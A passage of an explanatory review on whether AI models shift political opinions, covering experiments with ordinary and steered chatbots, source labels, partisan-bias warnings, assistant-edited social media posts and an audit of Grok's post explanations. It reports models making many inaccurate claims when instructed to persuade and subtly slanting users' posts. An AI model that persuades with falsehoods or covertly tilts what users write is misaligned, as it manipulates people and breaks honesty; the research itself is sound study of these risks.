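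The later experiment also used newer models, which may be more even-handed, so the first result could have been partly right about the assistants of early 2025. But the later experiment was better designed in almost every respect, and the researchers no longer claim that unsteered models persuade.

### Deliberately slanted writing suggestions

An assistant configured to favor one side can shift users' opinions without arguing with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had configured to suggest text for one side or the other. The suggestions affected what people wrote, and in a survey afterwards their opinions had shifted in the same direction. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues have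 since run further experiments with biased writing suggestions.

The researchers slanted these suggestions on purpose, but the results suggest how a strong enough slant in ordinary suggestions could matter. A person who accepts a suggested sentence has expressed the opinion under their own name and may come to see it as theirs. In Zu's data, people fairly often ask assistants for help with political writing.

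### The results on one scale

To compare the three main experiments, it helps to ask what each would mean for a policy that half of the public supports.

For the history summaries, suppose that opinions follow a bell curve and that half of Wikipedia's readers fall on the liberal side of some dividing line. Moving the whole curve by 0.14 standard deviations puts

Φ(0.14) = 0.556

of readers on that side, where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. Support rises from 50 to about 55.6 percent, or 5.6 points. Allowing for sampling error, the range runs from about 0.5 to 10.5 points.

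In the conversation experiment, the odds ratio R compares a conservative model with a liberal one, so it combines two effects. If the two models pull equally hard in opposite directions from a baseline of 50 percent, the share of people who end up on a given model's side is

√R / (1 + √R).

For R = 0.98, this is 49.7 percent, a change of about −0.3 points. For R between 0.82 and 1.17, the change ranges from −2.5 to +2.0 points.

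| Experiment | What people read or discussed | Compared with | Reported result | Approximate change from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potter and colleagues | Ordinary conversation about two candidates | Writing about politics | 1.5 to 2.3 points on a 0–100 scale | Not converted |
| Shu and colleagues | Default summary | Wikipedia | d = 0.14 | +5.6 points (0.5 to 10.5) |
| Shu and colleagues | Summary steered to be liberal | Wikipedia | d = 0.28 | +11 points (6 to 16) |
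| Aldahoul and colleagues | Ordinary conversation about a policy | Model with the opposite lean | Odds ratio 0.98 | −0.3 points (−2.5 to +2.0) |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | Conversation with a steered model | Ordinary conversation | Odds ratio 3.36 | +15 points (11 to 18) |

These conversions are rough. In the last row, the formula gives 15 points, but Aldahoul and colleagues report 10.6. Their odds ratios describe the effect on a given person, and the average effect on a group is smaller because many of its members are very unlikely to change sides. The range for ordinary conversation is therefore probably a little narrower than the table suggests. Potter's result has no conversion because most participants were close to 0 or 100, so the distribution was far from a bell curve.

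Before the experiment, Aldahoul and colleagues set an odds ratio of 1.25 for each model as the smallest effect they would consider meaningful. At a 50 percent baseline, that is 5.6 points, the same as the best estimate for an ordinary summary. The experiment should therefore have detected an effect that large from an ordinary conversation. It can't rule out an effect of 1 or 2 points, which is about the effect of one message from a human leader.

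The ranges for ordinary summaries and ordinary conversations overlap only between about 0.5 and 2 points. Chance alone could just barely explain the difference, so the studies' designs probably contributed too.

### Why a summary might move people when a conversation doesn't

The simplest explanation is that most participants never saw slanted answers. Aldahoul and colleagues classified models by their survey answers, which may be a poor guide to how a model answers someone who asks for pros and cons. In the earlier experiment, which used the same kind of chat window, participants asked for information in about two-thirds of their messages and for the model's position in only 3.5 percent.

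The classification of the models was also uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among those that represented the conservative side on policing. On a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 the average strong Republican, it scored 0.99 on a group of questions about guns and police in the 2024 survey, but 0.44 on policing in the 2022 survey, almost the same as the median voter. Participants who talked to it may therefore have heard nothing that a moderate would object to.

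In the paper, ordinary conversations "ended on" the model's side 50 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for steered ones, and the researchers present this as a check that the steering worked. The figure appears to count the side that participants chose at the end. If so, it only restates the result. If it instead described what the models said, it would support the explanation above, because it would mean that ordinary answers favored the model's measured side no more often than the other. A direct test would be to have independent readers rate the slant of each conversation, and then to check whether people's opinions moved more after the more slanted ones.

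Potter's team rated the conversations and found a clear slant toward Biden, and participants' opinions shifted in that direction. Shu's team found a liberal framing in GPT-4o's summaries, and readers' opinions shifted with it. The third experiment did not demonstrate a slant in the text or find such a shift. Three experiments are too few to establish a pattern, particularly when they differ in so many other ways.

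Readers of a historical summary get material that someone else has selected and arranged, whereas users in a conversation choose the questions and can ask for the other side. In the earlier experiment, they asked 3.3 questions on average. This should weaken the effect of a slanted selection of facts, but conversations can still persuade people, as those with the steered models did.

**Obscure events and familiar policies.** The history experiment used events that most Americans know little about, so readers had few facts to weigh against the summary. Most participants in the other experiment had presumably heard arguments about guns and immigration for years. Prior knowledge may make people harder to sway. Slanted search results on ranked-choice voting, for example, had less effect on people who already knew the topic. Potter's result fits this explanation less well, since participants already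 knew about Biden and Trump. And although the Seattle strike is obscure, participants were then asked about strikes in general, on which many must already have had opinions.

Shu and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Wikipedia, which has its own framing, so their result shows how the two differ but not how far either is from neutral. A comparison between two models could also miss an effect they share. If conservative and liberal models gave users the same expert consensus, both groups of users would change their opinions in the same way and the odds ratio would stay near 1. Aldahoul and colleagues guarded against this by also comparing each group with people who had no conversation or a balanced one, and again found no difference. A balanced conversation also had no detectable effect compared with no conversation.

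However, these results are averages. In DeliberationBench, near-ordinary conversations moved many people's answers, some in one direction and some in the other, and such changes would cancel out in a count of how many people chose each side.

Potter's study measured opinion on a 100-point scale, so it counted even a move from 8 to 11. The policy experiment made participants choose one side, so it missed anyone who became slightly less sure but did not switch. However, it did record the changes of side that decide elections.

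The evidence suggests that a single ordinary conversation about a familiar issue moves average opinion by 2 points at most, and possibly not at all. An ordinary answer may do more when it tells a story about something the reader doesn't know, but the only evidence for this is one experiment with a barely statistically significant result.

### The missing long trials

Each of these experiments measured opinion within minutes of one short session, so none could show whether small effects add up with repeated use. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), a press release about the history experiment, the sociologist Daniel Karell calls the effects "modest" but says they "could compound" for someone who often asks chatbots for facts. Aldahoul and colleagues raise the same possibility, although they expect the effect of any one conversation to fade.

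The evidence on how quickly these effects fade comes from steered assistants. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments in which models tried to persuade British adults on political issues. When the researchers recontacted participants in one experiment a month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. If the effects of ordinary answers fade at the same rate, a 2-point shift would shrink to a little under 1 point after a month. They might fade faster, because a user who has read a slightly tilted summary has no memorable argument to retain, or more slowly, because the user has no reason to suspect the summary and discount it.

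No published field experiment appears to have followed people's political opinions through weeks of ordinary use. Companies have long-term records of how people use their assistants. According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a paper on studying people's interactions with AI over time, such records are much more realistic than laboratory experiments but aren't designed to establish cause and effect. Someone whose questions become more liberal over six months may have changed because of the assistant, or because of a new job or a new president. Corporations also own much of this data, so few outsiders can study it.

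Small effects make a proper trial expensive. Suppose that researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point shift from a baseline of 50 percent, using the usual test of significance. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.02² ≈ 9,800,

or nearly 20,000 in total. Asking everyone's opinion beforehand would reduce this a good deal. If people's earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.8, about 3,500 per group would be enough. That is still well over three times as many people as in the history experiment, and the researchers would have to keep them using their assigned assistant for months.

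Such a trial would be more informative if it gave everyone an assistant and randomly varied how it framed political answers, with one group getting its default answers and another getting answers that independent readers had judged balanced. Comparing people who have an assistant with people who don't would mix the effect of its slant with every other effect of using it, and, as with X's feed, taking an assistant away from regular users might not reverse its influence. An AI company could run the trial on its own users, much as companies already test new features, but it would then be experimenting on people's political opinions. Potter and colleagues point out that ethical problems may hinder studies of voters outside a controlled setting.

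## Whether users respond to the source or to the argument

When Aldahoul and colleagues gave models a hidden instruction to argue one side, the models were about 10 points more persuasive than ordinary conversation, so what an assistant writes clearly matters. This result doesn't show whether users also respond to ChatGPT's name, as a churchgoer might respond to a bishop's.

To find out, researchers can do what Kelman and Hovland did with their radio talk, and change only the name attached to a text. Suppose one group reads nothing, and two other groups read the same case for a $15 minimum wage, which the researchers credit to ChatGPT in one group and to an economist in the other. Let Y(t, s) be average support, from 0 to 100, after people read text t from source s. If support is 50 without the text, 56 with ChatGPT's name on it and 58 with the economist's, then

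source effect = Y(t, economist) − Y(t, ChatGPT) = 58 − 56 = 2.

The text attributed to ChatGPT raised support by 6 points, and changing the named source would add another 2. Most large experiments with steered assistants instead keep the source the same and change the text, which shows how much the effect depends on the arguments.

### Steered assistants in three elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, tested steered assistants during the campaigns for the 2024 US presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the main US experiment, in which 2,306 Americans said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Each then talked to a model that argued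 for one of the candidates, chosen at random. The researchers told the model to be respectful, rely on facts and acknowledge the participant's views.

People who already preferred the candidate the model argued for came to prefer that candidate slightly more, and those who had opposed the candidate shifted further in the same direction. The Canadian and Polish experiments had similar results, and the effects were much larger than those usually reported for political advertising. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so its influence did not depend on their believing it was neutral.

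Facts and evidence about policy persuaded people more than discussion of the candidates' personalities. Part of the evidence is that the model became less persuasive when Lin and colleagues barred it from using facts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* objects that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general, so the loss of persuasion might not be due to the missing facts alone. Some of the models' factual claims were wrong, and in all three countries, models arguing for the candidate on the right made more inaccurate claims.

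### More claims, less accuracy

The companion study in *Science*, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, varied the arguments far more systematically, using 19 models and 707 political issues. University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports nearly 77,000 British participants and 91,000 conversations. A summary of the published article, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, gives 42,357 participants, perhaps because some people took part in more than one of the three experiments.

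Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies for each conversation. Telling it simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction, as did "deep canvassing", a technique in which campaigners draw out people's own experiences. AEI notes that campaigns have traditionally relied on fear, anger and hope rather than facts and evidence.

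The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but with so few strategies its 95 percent range runs from 0.05 to 0.99. In a more convincing analysis of all the experimental conditions, the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasion, and 75 percent among models post-trained by their developers. Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average.

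The study also found that assistants were more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message, as expected if they resemble opinion leaders. Conversation moved people 2.9 points further with GPT-4o and 3.6 points further with GPT-4.5. But the conversations averaged seven turns and had room for many more claims than the messages, so the extra persuasion may come from the number of claims rather than from the exchange itself.

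Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Overall, 81 percent of claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62 percent when the researchers told it to concentrate on information and 78 percent under the other strategies. The researchers estimate that a system combining the most persuasive features would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5, but that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

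When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," the study's co-author David Rand told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Lies do not seem to be less compelling either, which casts some doubt on the idea that users are weighing the arguments.

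### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared steered assistants with people in text conversations about British policy. AI moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000.

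The AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The researchers therefore limited one version of the AI to human length and speed and tested it against 43 of the debaters, who had by then received coaching based on the AI that had beaten them. The AI's advantage fell to 0.0 points, with a 95 percent range of −1.7 to 1.6.

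This comes close to a test of the source, because users who gave AI special credit should have found the slower version more persuasive than the debaters. But the slower AI also made more checkable claims, about 12 per conversation. The debaters made fewer than 5, a total implied by the finding that coaching had raised their claims by 1.6, or 54 percent. They matched the AI with less than half as many claims, so either people responded somewhat better to a human or the debaters used their claims better. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims across all the conversations, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance (−0.1 to 3.0). Without the slower AI, the estimate was that AI was 0.9 points more persuasive, which is also consistent with no difference.

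People were poor judges of whether claims were accurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why more claims might persuade. Each claim might add something, or a longer list might be more likely to include one that a particular person finds convincing. But people may also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. In that case they are using a cue, although it comes from the text and not from the speaker's identity.

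### What remains after ten months

About a third of the effect in the election experiments lasted more than a month, close to the share that remained for GPT-4o in the *Science* study. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again, usually about ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

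So about a seventh of AI's effect survived. If 40 percent survived each month at a constant rate, the share left after ten months would be

0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001,

or practically nothing. Opinions evidently slip back quickly at first and more slowly later. The comparison combines different studies and models, but even the low end of the ten-month estimate is far above what constant fading would leave. Estimates of repeated use that assume a constant rate could therefore miss a small, lasting part of each conversation's effect.

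In a separate experiment, AI and professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised 14.7 pence more per person, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

### Differences between frontier models

If arguments account for most of the persuasion, models that argue differently should have different effects. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* tested this with 19,145 Americans, using the issues of a $15 minimum wage and in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants. In the first experiment, models raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate.

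The second experiment, in November 2025, used newer models and had each argue against the participant's view. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the most answers (16.7 points), followed by GPT-5 (14.5), Gemini 3 (13.6) and Grok 4 (10.7). Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so Claude's lead over Grok is clear, but the order of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 is uncertain. General trust in AI can't explain the ranking, because all the participants were talking to an AI.

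The researchers also compared a plain instruction to persuade with the *Science* study's instruction about facts and evidence. The table gives the effects in percentage points, averaged over both issues.

| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction to use information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5's effect fell by almost half. The averages are imprecise because effects varied a lot between issues, but GPT-4.1 had shown a similar drop in the first experiment, from 17.1 to 12.7. The researchers had another model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten tactics. Opinions changed more in conversations where the model suggested something concrete to do, such as calling a state representative, and less where it rebutted the participant. Citing sources and numbers made no difference.

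This weakens but does not refute the claim that facts are what persuade people. The ratings measured how prominent sources and numbers were, whereas the *Science* study counted claims. The tactics were also not randomly assigned, so a model may suggest calling a representative only when the user already sounds convinced. Both studies still find that the effect depends heavily on what the model writes.

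The models were also more persuasive when they argued for the liberal position on these issues than against it. But the two groups of participants did not start with the same views, so the difference in persuasiveness may be due more to the participants than to the models.

### The same words under different labels

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, kept the text constant and varied the label. They had AI write messages about four policies that get little public attention, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and corrected the factual errors. They told some of their 1,601 American participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and showed the rest no label.

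The messages moved support by 9.7 points on average, and the label made no significant difference. People who saw the AI label moved 1.0 point less than those who saw the human one, with a 95 percent range from 2.9 points less to 0.8 more. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points. Of those who saw a label, 92 percent believed it. Only older participants seemed to respond less well to the AI label than to the human one.

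The result does not rule out a moderate penalty, such as a loss of 2.9 points, which would be about 30 percent of the average effect. Both labels included the word "expert", and the study gave people little reason to distrust either author. Participants probably also had weak opinions on these policies. Gallegos and colleagues wanted this because a label can reduce a message's effect only if the message is persuasive. But it makes the result a poor guide to issues like abortion or immigration, where people may pay more attention to the source.

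In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether the label given to a source changes how much a conversation persuades people. GPT-4o argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and in the other beliefs by about 5, with no significant difference between labels. The same model produced the arguments under both labels, but the text varied because each conversation depended on what the participant wrote.

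The "expert" label did not mention a human, and it fooled only some people. Of those who saw it, 45 percent clearly described a person in their comments afterwards, while 21 percent suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

Other evidence suggests that AI persuades people less when they know it is AI. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concludes that chatbots persuade people despite seeming to be AI. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of work including this study, reports that 554 people discussed Covid-19 conspiracy theories with a language model, and belief fell further when they thought they were talking to a human. Boissin and colleagues also cite a working paper in which AI-written corrections of false claims worked better under a human expert's name.

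Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure, since people can rate a source lower and still be influenced by it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes several experiments in which people rated messages lower when they carried an AI label. In one, readers thought the AI was less competent but were just as willing to use and share its advice. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis of 121 experiments that found no difference between AI and human communicators in their effect on attitudes, although AI had less effect on what people intended to do.

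These studies suggest that, on average, an AI label makes a message only slightly less persuasive, if at all. Any reduction seems small compared with the effect of the text.

### A warning before the conversation

The labels in these studies were politically neutral. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how users respond when they hear that the assistant favors the other political side. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

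Before the conversation, participants were randomly assigned to see no warning, a general warning that AI can be biased, or one of two warnings about partisan bias. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), an earlier version of the paper, gives the wording. In the lighter partisan warning, Republicans read that models like ChatGPT learn from a lot of left-leaning material, and Democrats read that these models learn from a lot of right-leaning material. The stronger one added facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans read that he had compared Trump to Hitler and donated to Democrats, and Democrats read that he had donated $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Because all of these claims were true, critics could give ChatGPT a partisan reputation in either direction without lying.

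Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, so the warning reduced the change by

(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 = 28 percent,

with a 95 percent range of 16 to 40 percent. The lighter warning reduced it by 23 percent. The general warning had no detectable effect. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34 percent abandoned it without a warning and 22 percent did so after the strongest one. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

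The 28 percent may understate how much persuasion the warning removed. DiGiuseppe and Robison chose participants because they had just agreed with a mistaken statement, and some would have agreed less the second time even without talking to anyone. Every group had a conversation, so the experiment cannot measure this drop. If it accounted for 0.2 of the 1.20 points, ChatGPT's real effect would be 1.0 point and the warning would have removed 34 percent of it, still leaving most of the effect.

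In the transcripts, people who saw the strongest version of the warning wrote more and argued back more, rather than ignoring ChatGPT. This suggests that the partisan label affected how they dealt with the arguments, so it is misleading to treat the effects of source and argument as separate and additive.

### Assistants that take a party's side

In the warning experiment, ChatGPT had the same instructions in every group, and only its reputation differed. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) instead used two assistants built to have a political leaning, both running on GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news sites and had instructions to reflect a left-leaning outlook, and the other did the same for the right. The researchers showed participants examples of the outlets each assistant used, and most participants correctly identified its leaning.

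In the first of two experiments, 412 Americans rated their trust in political headlines from 1 to 5, checked them with the assistants and rated them again. When an assistant correctly called a headline true, trust rose by 0.93 points, and when it correctly called one false, trust fell by 0.78. For true headlines, trust rose slightly more when the assistant shared the user's politics. The effect size was 0.11 on a scale from 0 (the two groups' answers overlap completely) to 1 (they don't overlap at all). For false headlines, a political match made no difference.

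Participants also followed the assistants' incorrect verdicts. When an assistant wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by 0.96 points, as much as it rose after a correct verdict. This suggests that participants did not weigh the evidence carefully. Every answer began with a one-word verdict, which people could accept without reading on. The two assistants were also more alike than their politics suggest, because both had to consult fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible. Participants might have been less willing to accept verdicts from an assistant restricted to partisan outlets. The results also concern trust in headlines, which is different from opinions on policy.

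In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to write down their position on an issue they cared about and then discuss it with a chatbot. The chatbot presented itself as a member of the participant's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. The researchers assigned both at random, so some Democrats talked to a Republican chatbot that agreed with them and others to a Democratic chatbot that disagreed.

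Nobody's position on the issue moved noticeably toward or away from the middle, but participants' views of the parties changed. After hearing a member of the other party agree with them, they felt 4.3 points warmer toward that party on a 100-point scale than people who had heard a member of their own party agree. They also thought its members' views were 11.3 points closer to their own. When a member of their own party disagreed with them, they cooled toward it by 2.3 points. Nearly all of these effects had disappeared when Kim and colleagues questioned participants again at least four weeks later.

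A party label on a chatbot did not seem to work like a politician's endorsement, since participants did not shift toward a fellow partisan who disagreed with them. But the study's design may partly explain this. Participants had chosen issues that mattered to them, and the chatbot was there to discuss those issues rather than to persuade. An anonymous Democrat also has much less standing than a president, and about a quarter of participants misjudged which position the chatbot had taken.

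### How this compares with clergy and party leaders

Attributing a message to clergy also seems to matter less than one might expect. Religious messages had an advantage of about 1 point over similar secular ones, the same as the difference between Gallegos and colleagues' human and AI labels. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

Party leaders can sway people without giving an argument, as Trump did when Republicans heard only his position. No experiment described here gave people an assistant's position on a policy without an argument. A test could tell some voters only that ChatGPT favors a ballot measure and others only that it opposes the measure, then compare their votes. Without such a test, we can't tell whether assistants supply cues in the strict sense, meaning positions that people adopt because of who holds them. The closest evidence is that people followed wrong verdicts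 on headlines, though those verdicts came with an explanation.

Afrouzi and colleagues' model, in which a name matters only if it is both surprising and informative, helps explain the label results. Someone who considers an AI and an unnamed expert about equally reliable has no reason to respond differently to them, unless they learn that the AI favors the other party. The model fits Kim and colleagues' experiment less well. In that experiment, the surprising combinations of party and position had the largest effects, but they changed people's views of the parties and not of the issue.

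### Neutrality as a cue

Boissin and colleagues say their result counts against the idea that assistants persuade people because they seem impartial, since the "expert" was just as persuasive. But most people would probably expect an unnamed expert to be fairly impartial too. Neither source had an obvious political side, so the experiment could not show how much less persuasive either would be with one. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment suggests that having one would reduce the effect by about a quarter. So apparent neutrality does seem to work as a cue, though mainly by giving people no reason to resist.

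Assistants may not keep that advantage. Most people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's unwarned group had no strong view of ChatGPT's politics, but Republicans were already more likely than Democrats to think it biased against them. Trump and Musk call AI "woke". Some on the left are urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, partly because of donations by AI companies and their executives.

An assistant's partisan reputation could affect whether people choose it more than how they respond to it. In He and colleagues' second experiment, 293 participants picked their own fact-checker. Most liberals (89 percent) chose the left-leaning one, and most conservatives (64 percent) chose the right-leaning one.

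Suppose that an assistant moves a willing user 2 points toward its own side, and that users who think it belongs to the other party move 28 percent less, or 1.4 points. If everyone used one left-leaning assistant, liberals would move 2 points to the left and conservatives 1.4. If people instead chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning assistant as those participants did, the average changes would be

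liberals: 0.89 × 2 − 0.11 × 1.4 ≈ 1.6 points to the left;

conservatives: 0.64 × 2 − 0.36 × 1.4 ≈ 0.8 points to the right.

Both groups still move in the same direction if they only distrust an assistant, but they move in opposite directions if people choose their own assistants. That would undo the convergence Matthews expects. The example probably exaggerates how far people would sort themselves, since they mainly want help with work and few choose an assistant for its politics. It also assumes the assistants have different slants, but apart from Grok the leading ones seem to lean much the same way.

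It is also unclear whether an assistant would gain influence over supporters of the party it seemed to favor. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test this, since they told no participants that ChatGPT was on their side. In He and colleagues' experiment, an assistant that matched the user's party had only a slight advantage, and the fellow partisans in Kim and colleagues' study changed nobody's mind. This evidence suggests that a partisan reputation would reduce an assistant's influence over the opposing side without adding much influence over the side it seemed to favor.

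## Whether influence passes from users to other people

In the two-step flow, opinion leaders matter because of the people they talk to. If someone asks ChatGPT about a ballot measure and then explains it to a neighbor, that person is the opinion leader and ChatGPT is a source. People who consult AI about politics tend to follow politics already, so they may well be the people others ask. An assistant's framing can also reach other people in writing, when users let the assistant edit their posts or ask it questions in public.

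```
Private answer:  media → assistant → user
Retelling:       media → assistant → user → people the user talks to
Edited post:     user's draft → assistant → post → people who read it
Public answer:   media → assistant → everyone who reads the thread
```

### What people lose when they retell the news

In 2018 the political scientists James Druckman, Matthew Levendusky and Audrey McLain showed that partisan television can influence people who don't watch it. In their experiment, people who had seen a partisan program talked with people who had not, and persuaded some of them. How this worked depended on whether everyone in the group supported the same party. Because partisan programs argue for a side, the experiment is a better guide to assistants steered to favor a side than to assistants' ordinary answers.

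People also leave out much of the content when they retell it. *Learning about politics from others gives you less information* (Carlson, 2019) describes an experiment modeled on the game of telephone. Participants read a nonpartisan Reuters article about the US economy in the first quarter of 2017 and wrote a message telling someone else about it. Their messages were much shorter and less precise than the article. Republicans described the economy under President Trump more positively, and Democrats more negatively.

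In a second experiment, a nationally representative sample read either the article or one of these messages. People who read a message learned fewer facts than people who read the article, unless the message's writer knew more about politics than they did and belonged to the same party. In that case they learned as many, though the journal version, *Through the Grapevine* (Carlson, 2019), reports that they evaluated the facts differently. Readers of the article thought the economy was doing worse, while readers of the messages did not change their views.

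If people retell ChatGPT's answers in the same way, they will mostly replace its choice of emphasis with their own politics. Carlson tested only one rather dull topic, and real listeners can ask questions. Still, word of mouth looks like a poor way to pass on a mild slant, though it reaches many people. About a third of Americans learn about politics mainly from their peers, according to Carlson's later book, also called *Through the Grapevine*.

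### Posts that assistants edit

When an assistant writes a user's message to other people, none of its content is lost in retelling. Jakesch and colleagues set up their writing assistant to favor one side. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) instead told models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning.

Researchers asked nine models to turn arguments into social media posts and to improve existing posts, on 13 contested topics. Five text classifiers then scored each original and edited version from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor) by comparing it with texts that people had labeled. The main analysis left out edits that reversed the writer's position, since few users would publish them.

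The models still moved posts in a consistent direction on most topics. In *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) report that the edits favored positions including gun control, marijuana legalization and feminism, and opposed others including atheism and the death penalty. Clearer writing alone would not explain this, because it would make supporters' posts more supportive and opponents' posts more opposed, and the two effects would roughly cancel out.

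Part of the shift may also come from a tendency to sound positive rather than from politics. Google's Gemma 3 made tweets more favorable on every topic except atheism, including tweets about both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The opinions models gave when asked directly correlated only moderately (0.41) with the direction of their edits. On atheism, they expressed a positive opinion but edited posts against it. A political questionnaire might therefore not reveal how a model edits.

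### How a network could add up small shifts

Nobody read the edited posts. To estimate what they might do across a social network, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of how opinions spread. Each person starts with an opinion x(0) and updates it at every step:

x(t+1) = λ · x(0) + (1 − λ) · (weighted average of the opinions in the posts the person reads),

where λ is the person's stubbornness. In the simplest version, when someone with opinion x has an assistant edit a post, the post expresses

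f(x) = m · x + (1 − m) · ν,

where ν is the position the assistant treats as neutral. The smaller m is, the harder the edit pulls toward ν. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the assistant to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone and never changes position.

Suppose that everyone starts at 0.5 with a stubbornness of 0.3, and that an assistant with m = 0.9 and ν = 0.7 edits every post. The first posts express 0.52, a shift of 0.02, and readers move to 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.52 = 0.514. Their next posts start from 0.514, and editing raises them to about 0.533, which moves readers to about 0.523. The steps get smaller, and the average settles near 0.538. If everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much influence as they receive, the network multiplies the first shift by

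(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) = 0.7 / 0.37 ≈ 1.9.

With a stubbornness of 0.1, the multiplier is 4.7. With 0.6, it is only about 0.6, so the network weakens the shift.

The researchers also ran simulations on a network of about 80,000 Twitter users. In the abortion simulations, 60 percent of users always had Gemma 3 edit their posts, and average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the initial shift. The network and the edits were real, but the researchers drew each user's opinion and stubbornness at random from distributions they chose. The underlying model has some support from experiments with people, but a stubbornness of 0.3 means taking 70 percent of one's opinion from other people's posts. That might be realistic for an unfamiliar subject, but hardly for abortion, on which many people have held the same view for years.

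### X's "Explain this post" button

On X, users can click a button to have Grok explain someone else's post. Tsirtsis and colleagues re-created this feature from X's published instructions and generated five explanations for each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Each explanation contained three claims, and they used GPT-5.4 to classify all 1,170 claims.

For pro-choice posts, 35 percent of the claims supported the post and 10 percent opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the post and 4 percent opposed it. The statistical model's estimate of the difference in support was 24 percentage points, with a 95 percent range of 9 to 38.

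The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Most of the difference came from the guideline to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". Without it, the difference was not statistically significant. Grok's answers to ordinary political questions leaned slightly liberal in Aldahoul and colleagues' test, so one line of instructions can apparently reverse a model's usual slant within a single feature. The audit covered one topic and relatively few posts, and did not measure how the explanations affected readers.

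### Talking to a person after talking to a chatbot

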